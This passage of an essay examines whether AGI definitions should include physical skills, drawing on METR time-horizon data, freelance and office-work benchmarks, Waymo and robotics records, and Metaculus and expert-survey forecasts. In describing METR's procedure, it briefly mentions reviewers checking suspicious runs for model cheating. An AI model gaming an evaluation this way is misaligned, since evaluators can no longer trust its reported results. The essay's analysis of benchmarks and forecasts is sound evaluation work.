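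Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about the limits, but the chess example shows only that people aren't the best at chess. Someone can have a wide range of abilities without being the best at any of them. "General" also rarely means "unlimited" in ordinary use; a general store, for example, sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

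Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also provide skills people lack. Their measure of it would be how quickly it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's emphasis on learning.

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Hassabis for defining AGI by "cognitive tasks" because that seems to leave out physical ones such as walking. Their own goal covers everything important that people do, which presumably includes nursing and plumbing. But they also think specialised systems will outperform general ones and that AI needn't be general to be extremely useful. On this view, developers have good reason to build a system that works only on a computer, but not to call it general. Someone also has to decide which tasks count as "important", much as someone has to decide which tasks fall within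 a definition's "scope".

### Intelligences that can't be ranked on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a deeper problem. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and argue that no single number can measure it:

1. To rank all minds on one scale, someone has to list the kinds of task, give each a weight and combine the scores.
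2. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no list or set of weights is uniquely correct.
3. For any scoring system, another that is about as plausible will therefore give a very different result.
4. So no single ranking captures how intelligent different minds are.

GPT-5's scores are an extreme example of the third step. It scores 100% if only reading, writing and mathematics count, and 0% if only memory storage counts. Few people would find either scope plausible, but many scopes in between are reasonable.

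The argument still allows some comparisons. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights for those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. The ranking depends on the weights when each side is better at something, as with a language model and a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such mixed results to remain normal. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it may be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, even within the same field.

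In their view, as in Chollet's, no single scope is correct, so there is no special reason to include the physical world or to leave it out. They warn that excluding vision would leave out a huge part of most people's cognition, and say that grasping with five fingers also requires intelligence. But they think it equally unfair to require a machine to succeed in the environments people happen to favour.

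A robot that misses the cup when pouring coffee may still be highly intelligent, because one surprising failure doesn't prove a general lack of ability. Likewise, a score of 100% on every written task doesn't show that a model could make coffee.

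## Records of AI at digital and physical work

Records of real work can show whether AI is better, or improving faster, at tasks that can be done on a computer than at tasks that can't. The best-known measure of AI's digital work is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

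### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
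3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model that must succeed 80% of the time can therefore handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

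Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

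Opus 4.6's time horizon is twice GPT-5.2's at a 50% success rate but almost the same at 80%, so it improved mostly on long tasks that it still often fails.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tests could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its test set to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

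The rate of improvement depends on the period. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March, so these figures are approximate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

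Doublings in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but much harder beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

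### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it in October 2025. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Human graders compared each AI submission with the freelancer's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. They accepted the best system's work on 2.5% of projects. That result predates the current models, but by then METR had already measured time horizons of about two hours.

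GDPval, which OpenAI published a month earlier, found much better results for AI. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the person's in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

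OpenAI has since made a harder internal version, GDPval v2, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's result on a separate test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, where Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. Counting only questions answered correctly every time is more useful for an employer who can't check every answer.

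The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both cover digital work, but their tasks differ. A GDPval task comes with the relevant files and usually ends in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require a finished animation or a set of building plans in which every part fits together. If a model does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be acceptable only about 3% of the time.

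### Why long horizons coexist with unfinished projects

Even on METR's own tasks, a model is expected to fail about half the time at its 50% horizon. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so asking again wouldn't help a client whose project falls in the second group.

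How well AI does a task depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In a 2025 paper, METR found that models do much worse on "messier" tasks, and later work found another substantial drop when people judged the whole result. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but someone has to watch an animation to tell whether the character walks properly. Developers can therefore easily reward a model in training for working code, but not for an animation that a client would like.

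Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests in November and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One asked models to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which, like designing evaluations, involves nothing physical.

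Workers' familiarity with their jobs explains less of why models do so badly at freelance projects. METR times people who are new to a task, whom it compares to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster, so a two-hour METR task might take the person who normally does it twenty minutes. That is a good reason not to expect a model with an eight-hour horizon to replace an employee for a day. But freelancers, like the people METR times, usually start without much background.

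### Records from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at work its employees need done. On tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The October rates are lower than the curve implied by Opus 4.6's two horizons predicts for METR tasks of those lengths (about 70% and 61%), even though OpenAI's agents in October used newer models.

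Success also varied greatly between kinds of research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. All of these tasks are digital, so a single horizon for "digital work" would hide differences that a manager needs to know about.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overestimate the horizon by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI. He also says that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

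The 80% horizon can grow slowly while the 50% horizon grows rapidly. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two ranges of task length suggests that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because two points can't establish the shape of a curve and the 80% values lie far outside the measured range. But it suggests that the agents became much better at difficult tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. An estimate of when AI will be useful with supervision could therefore be right even if an estimate of when it can work alone is years too early.

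Naam's title goes too far, since METR has said for some time that its tasks are cleaner than most work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. But his figures are still evidence against using the benchmark to forecast automation directly.

Newer models haven't removed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch's work is a narrow sample, but most of it can be done at a computer, so this failure would still count under a definition of AGI limited to digital work.

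### Driverless taxis

Driving is the physical job for which AI has the best public record. In February 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

A peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had about 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Although Waymo employees carried out the study, the company's crash counts are easier to check than most claims about AI because American companies must report driverless crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator.

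Waymo's cars have a low crash rate in the areas the company chooses to serve, which doesn't show that they can drive wherever people can. Remote assistants also help when a car's software can't determine what to do. Early in 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. The company says they respond to requests from the cars but don't steer them. With more than 40 cars per assistant, people clearly aren't doing most of the driving, but the service still relies on them in part.

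Unusual situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and a backlog formed while the cars blocked traffic. A human driver would need no special training to notice that the lights were out across a whole neighbourhood. That same month, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses, as many human drivers also do.

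### Robots in warehouses, factories and homes

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a programmed movement in a space that engineers have arranged for them, so the number is weak evidence of physical understanding. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, and most of its robots also work in buildings designed for them, where they move shelves and packages.

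Handling varied objects is harder. Amazon says Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, can handle about 75% of the kinds of items it stocks and asks a person for help with the rest. The robotics company Figure says one of its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during 11 months at a BMW factory. That is real production work, but loading sheet metal at one station doesn't show that the robot could do an unrelated physical task, such as preparing food.

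Homes are the least predictable workplace, and there is little evidence of how well robots work in them. The company 1X began taking orders for its NEO household robot in October 2025, and planned for staff to operate it remotely during chores it hadn't learned. Unless buyers know how often staff take over, they can't tell how much of the housework the robot does by itself. These are all company claims, with no independent reporting like the crash reports that exist for cars.

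### Rates of progress in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published results to compare AI progress in several areas. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

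Computer use has since provided a partial check. OSWorld tests simple jobs such as changing a setting or editing a file. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* noted that its tasks took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version, so models caught up quickly. Much of their early difficulty came from clicking in the wrong place, which shows that digital work can also require precise vision.

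The delay from a slower rate is easy to calculate. If the horizon is now h and doubles every D months, it reaches a target H after

D × log₂(H/h)

months. Suppose the target is 40 hours, a working week. Four months is close to the doubling time for software, and 20 months is METR's estimate for Tesla.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.8 years | 8.9 years |
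| 1 minute | 3.7 years | 18.7 years |

With the same one-hour start, the slower domain reaches the target about seven years later. If it were the last ability AGI required, P − R would be about seven, so dropping the physical requirement would bring AGI forward by about seven years. The starting point matters less than the rate. A domain that starts at one minute and doubles every four months still reaches the target more than five years before one that starts at one hour and doubles every 20 months.

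But a 40-hour target means different things in the two columns. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split them up. A long drive is much closer to a series of short drives than to a week spent debugging a program, in which each discovery affects the next step. A longer horizon in software mostly means that a model can do harder work, while in driving it mostly means that the system makes fewer mistakes per hour.

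METR also measured driving differently, using reports from Tesla owners on how far their cars travelled between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system stops steering. METR converted those distances into times and multiplied the average by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a system that fails at random once every k minutes on average has a 50% chance of failing within 0.69k minutes. A car that averaged 100 minutes between disengagements would have a horizon of 69 minutes. This estimate would be too long if owners use the system mainly on roads they know it can handle, or too short if cautious drivers take over unnecessarily.

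The 20-month doubling time for Tesla's system also shouldn't be applied to automated driving in general, let alone to cooking or nursing. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but left it out because the company doesn't publish the necessary data.

A time horizon makes no sense in some domains. METR found that models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so there was no useful length at which performance fell to half. For a robot, a ten-second task such as threading a needle may be far harder than carrying boxes for an hour.

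### Explanations for the lag in physical work

Letting a person control the same machine is one way to test whether its hardware is responsible for a failure. When a Tesla owner takes over and drives on, the engine, brakes and steering are adequate, but the sensors could still be at fault because a person sees better than the car's cameras in some conditions. Household robots can also do more when a person operates them remotely than they do alone. Hardware explains more of the failure when even a skilled operator fails, as with robot hands that can't feel a thread or recover a slipping glass.

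Scarce data explains the slow progress of household robots better than that of self-driving cars. Few recordings capture the forces a hand uses to fold a shirt, but Tesla has recordings from billions of miles of driving. If the quantity of data were all that mattered, Tesla's system should have been one of the fastest to improve. But even a large fleet records few examples of any particular rare event, and drivers encounter new rare events fairly often.

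Safety requirements explain much of the delay between a machine that usually works and one that people can use. Nobody can undo a serious crash the way a programmer can rerun failed code. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles, or more than 16,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. A car that completes an hour's drive without help half the time is far from good enough, while a coding agent with a one-hour horizon is already useful. Safety also slows learning, because engineers can't let a car learn from thousands of real collisions. But these requirements can't explain every Tesla disengagement, since many happen when the driver thinks the car is about to make a mistake.

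The remaining possible explanation is a lack of understanding. Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving work, said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done", partly because remote staff still supported them. The failures at dark traffic lights and school buses fit his view, but they don't point clearly to a lack of *physical* understanding. The cars could predict where a bus would be in two seconds, but they had trouble with what its lights required them to do, or with deciding to proceed without permission. Laboratory robot tests are better evidence of spatial mistakes because they separate judgment from slow controls and poor sensors.

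Waymo's record counts against a strong version of the physical requirement. Its cars do a demanding physical job with fewer serious crashes than human drivers, relying on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and years of specialised engineering rather than general intelligence. Some physical work evidently doesn't require human-level physical understanding, although such understanding may still be the most efficient way to handle all physical work.

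No single explanation covers both the taxi and the household robot. Some of the problems, such as rare situations and results that are hard to check, also occur in research planning, management and client projects. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that its benchmarks don't test. Limiting the scope to digital work would exclude most of nursing but keep much of management. If the kind of judgment that managers need improves as slowly as Tesla's driving did, R will also be late, and leaving out physical work will bring AGI forward by much less than seven years.

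## Forecasts: how the date changes with the definition

If robots improve only as fast as METR found Tesla's driver assistance did, requiring physical skill could delay AGI by about seven years. Another way to estimate the delay is to ask the same people to forecast AGI under two definitions that differ only in whether they require physical skill. The difference between their dates would be the delay they expect. There seems to be no published pair of forecasts like this. The closest is on Metaculus, whose users have been predicting the dates of two versions of AGI since 2020.

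### Metaculus's two questions

A user named Anthony (2020) wrote the weaker question, which is about the first "weakly general" AI system. This question's criteria appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The stronger question is about the first "general AI system", and Philosophy Bear quotes its criteria.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
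|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema test | Average 90% on questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field |
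| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None |
| Physical task | None | Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari by robot, following instructions written for people |

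Only the stronger question includes a physical task, and it is modest. One successful assembly is enough, so a robot could meet the criterion without being able to cook or rewire a house. The system also gets suitable robot hardware, so the task tests control more than engineering. The weaker question goes beyond text too, because the exam and the game both require vision.

The two questions also have different standards for human ability. Metaculus describes the weaker criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. The stronger criteria need only be achievable by "at least some humans", according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of that question. Philosophy Bear thinks a solid majority of people would fail the weaker set and almost nobody would pass the stronger one. The exam gives some support to his first claim, since by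 definition three-quarters of the students who take it score below the 75th percentile.

The weaker question also restricts training data, which the stronger one does not. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams, and data drawn from much of the internet probably contains far more. A model trained on that data could be excellent at mathematics and still not qualify. In Chollet's terms, the weaker question restricts experience as well as requiring skill.

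### The gap between the dates

In August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027, meaning that forecasters as a group thought the milestone was as likely to come before that date as after it. The median for its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. The table shows both medians from August 2025 to late October 2026, the date of the newest Metaculus figures.

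| Time of forecast | Median, weaker question | Median, stronger question | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | 4.3 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the gap shrank because the weaker milestone moved 16 months later, while the stronger one moved only three months later. This is not evidence that forecasters have come to see the physical requirement as less of an obstacle. From July to October 2026, both dates moved earlier, the weaker by about a year and the stronger by about two. Greater optimism about robots could explain the larger shift, but so could greater optimism about any of the stronger question's other criteria.

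The forecast date for the weaker definition moved later while AI models improved a great deal, possibly because the question requires someone to demonstrate a qualifying system, or its developers to state credibly that it qualifies. Companies have little reason to retrain a model on fewer than ten SAT exams or test it on an old Atari game, so forecasters may partly be predicting whether anyone will do so.

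The forecasts are also much less certain than the medians alone suggest. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the stronger question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the weaker question, it ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, so it started about a month before the date of the forecast. A past date is possible because Metaculus uses the date on which developers first publicly describe a qualifying system, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may therefore think that such a system already exists, and others may not have updated their predictions.

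### What the gap contains

Let W be the date on which a system meets the weaker criteria, S the date on which one meets all the stronger criteria, and N the date on which one meets all the stronger criteria except the model car. Then

S − W = (S − N) + (N − W)

The physical requirement accounts only for S − N. The other differences, such as the longer Turing test and the programming problems, account for N − W. In the earlier arithmetic, N equals R, and S equals the later of P and R.

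Metaculus has estimates for S and W but not for N. If N is November 2029, the model car adds one year to the stronger date, and the other criteria account for the remaining 2.2 years of the gap. If the two-hour Turing test is the last criterion to be met, N and S are the same and the car adds nothing. This is quite possible, because judges who know how AI systems fail can use the two hours to look for remaining weaknesses, such as poor memory or bad spatial judgment.

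The model car could also add more than 3.2 years. The weaker question has odd restrictions that the stronger one lacks, so a system might meet all the stronger question's digital criteria before any system meets the weaker question's. N would then come before W. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the model car's effect only if N is no earlier than W.

Combining medians from different groups of forecasters can be misleading. In a third Metaculus question, forecasters expect superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the system that can build a model car. But the sum of two medians generally isn't the median of the sum, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for the stronger AGI question. Some people may still expect superintelligence to arrive first.

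### A narrower scope with a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), it requires an AI to outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person costs. In the April and May 2026 survey, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

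Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panel member considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance reaches 50% only after that.

In March 2026, Metaculus's median for the stronger question was August 2032, about 18 years earlier than the experts' date, although that question requires a robot and the panel's definition doesn't. Taken at face value, the comparison would mean that leaving out physical work *postpones* AGI by 18 years. No consistent forecaster could believe this, because a system that meets a list of requirements also meets any shorter version of the list:

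P(digital and physical requirements met by year t) ≤ P(digital requirements met by year t)

Other differences must therefore outweigh the difference in scope. One is how well a system must perform. An AI could pass all four tests in Metaculus's stronger question without being much good as a manager or an architect. The panel's AGI has to do nearly all of what such people do, better than most of them and at a limited cost. AI still fails at many long digital projects, so the panel's standard is much harder to meet even without requiring a robot.

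The date also depends on who is forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but the evidence is limited because someone can underestimate progress over the next 18 months and still be right about 2050. The comparison also doesn't show who is best at predicting progress in robotics.

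Even identical criteria can produce different dates. When traders on Manifold bet on a copy of Metaculus's stronger question, their expected date was 2036, more than five years after Metaculus's latest median. Part of the difference arises because Manifold's figure is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can raise considerably. The two figures may also come from different months.

Chollet has the opposite combination, a broad definition and an early date. His foundation's definition of AGI includes physical skills, yet in 2025 he said he expected AGI in about five years. He and the institute's panel clearly disagree about much more than whether to include physical skills.

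Some forecasts don't specify a scope. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee asks how anyone could score this a year later. Benaich scored his own ten predictions from the previous year, judging two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But if a model can do all office work by the end of 2027 and no robot can make a bed, he could reasonably count "AGI 2027" as either right or wrong.

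### The same scope, decades apart

A gap of a few years between forecasts is easier to interpret if we know how much forecasts differ when the scope stays the same. A survey by AI Impacts, a research group, allows this comparison. In late 2023, it asked 2,778 AI researchers about the future of the field and randomly assigned them different descriptions of full automation.

Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

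Both descriptions include physical work. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the descriptions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gap. The wording itself seems to have changed how people thought about the problem. Perhaps "every occupation" made them picture particular jobs, such as nursing, and "every task" didn't.

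When two forecasting questions are worded differently, a gap of three or five years between their forecasts could easily come from the wording.

The same survey also asked about individual milestones. The researchers' median estimate was about 17 years for a machine that could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and about 22 years for one that could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. So in 2023, AI researchers expected some physical work to take longer than most digital tasks but less time than the hardest ones. If they were right about that order, dropping the wiring requirement from a definition of AGI that also required original mathematics would not make AGI arrive any earlier.

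### Coding, AI research and office work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts much narrower milestones. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
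|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three colleagues use the same definition and model, neither of which involves robots, and all three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their median dates still differ by more than two years, and the dates by which they are 90% confident the definition will be met differ by 40 years.

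The group's simplest method shows how such dates depend on a few guesses. It starts with the speed-up U that AI gives programmers, where U = 1 means no speed-up, and assumes that U − 1 keeps doubling every D months. The number of months until an automated coder is then

D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is the speed-up today and U₁ is the speed-up an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's estimates are U₀ = 2, U₁ = 20 and D = 5. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that D is closer to 3.5 months, and using that figure instead brings the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

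Larger revisions have come from changing the model. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the new model assumed less help from AI before full automation. Although the two models had the same scope, their dates differed by about as much as those for Metaculus's two questions.

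The forecast date moved again in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had considered an acceleration of that size very unlikely so soon. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's own median for this milestone had been around 2030, according to the blogger thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

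Others are less sure. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI and Google are also evidence against such early dates.

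Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This milestone requires an AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The institute's experts put their milestone in 2050. Both definitions leave out the physical world, yet the two forecasts still differ by about two decades. Some of that gap may come from the six months between the forecasts and the assumption that nobody slows development, but most of it is probably a disagreement about how quickly AI will progress.

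### Dates by length of task

Another way to define AGI is by how long its tasks take people. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The AI has no time limit. METR's time horizon is similar but applies to one set of tests.

- A one-second AGI can recognise objects and has basic intuitions about physics, such as what happens when someone pushes a string.
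- A one-hour AGI can do most tasks in white-collar jobs, sit exams and learn the rules of new games.
- A one-day AGI can develop new apps, negotiate business deals and run scientific experiments.
- A one-month AGI can carry out plans such as founding a company, and make new scientific discoveries.
- A one-year AGI can do basically everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts.

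Ngo therefore treats some intuitive physics as one of the *easiest* parts of intelligence. He thinks the difficult part is staying coherent over a long task. In 2023, he considered existing systems one-second AGIs and guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. On that assumption, getting from t₁ to t₂ takes

1.5 × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

years. A working year has about 250 days, so going from a one-day AGI to a one-year AGI would take 1.5 × 2.4, or 3.6 years. Ngo said he could easily be persuaded to halve or double his rate, which gives a range of 1.8 to 7.2 years. Choosing between a day and a year could therefore change the date of a purely cognitive AGI by as much as everything that separates Metaculus's two questions.

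One commenter doubted that length is the right measure. In his view, the obstacle is developing new concepts over a long period, whether or not they concern physical objects. He imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a machine unlike anything described on the internet. After weeks of taking it apart and adjusting it, the tinkerer could answer new questions about it in a second, and the commenter thought no language model could ever do the same. He said that building up a new field of mathematics was similar. By contrast, he expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, although that also takes a person a month. If he is right, R is late, and dropping the physical requirement won't bring AGI much closer.

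The discussion of Ngo's post also contains a rare direct estimate of the physical delay. Ngo predicted that at the end of 2025, the best people would still be better than AI at writing novels, following a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and doing typical manual labour. Another commenter agreed and expected AI to do all these things by the end of 2027, except that manual labour "might take another year or two". This is a casual remark from 2023, but its two estimates are easier to compare than those from different surveys because one person made both at the same time and in the same terms.

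### How many years the requirement adds

Broader definitions of AGI don't consistently have later forecast dates. Of the two latest median dates, one is for a definition that includes physical work and the other is for a definition that doesn't.

| Forecast | Scope | Bar | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, automated coder | Coding at an AI company | More useful than all the company's human engineers | Three modellers, August 2026 | November 2027 to January 2030 |
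| Lifland and colleagues, white-collar work | All non-physical work | Better than top experts | The same group, enlarged, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Text, images and a video game | Typical graduate | About 1,800 site users, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Ngo, AGI for tasks of several days | Most cognitive tasks | Most experts with the same number of days | One researcher, 2023 | About 2029 to 2030 |
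| Chollet | Any skill a human can learn | Learns as efficiently as people | One researcher, 2025 | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Text, images, audio, code and one robot task | At least some people | About 1,900 site users, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | All work, including physical | Better and cheaper than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical work | Top 10% of experts, with a limit on cost | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
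| AI Impacts, every occupation | All work, including physical | Better and cheaper than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

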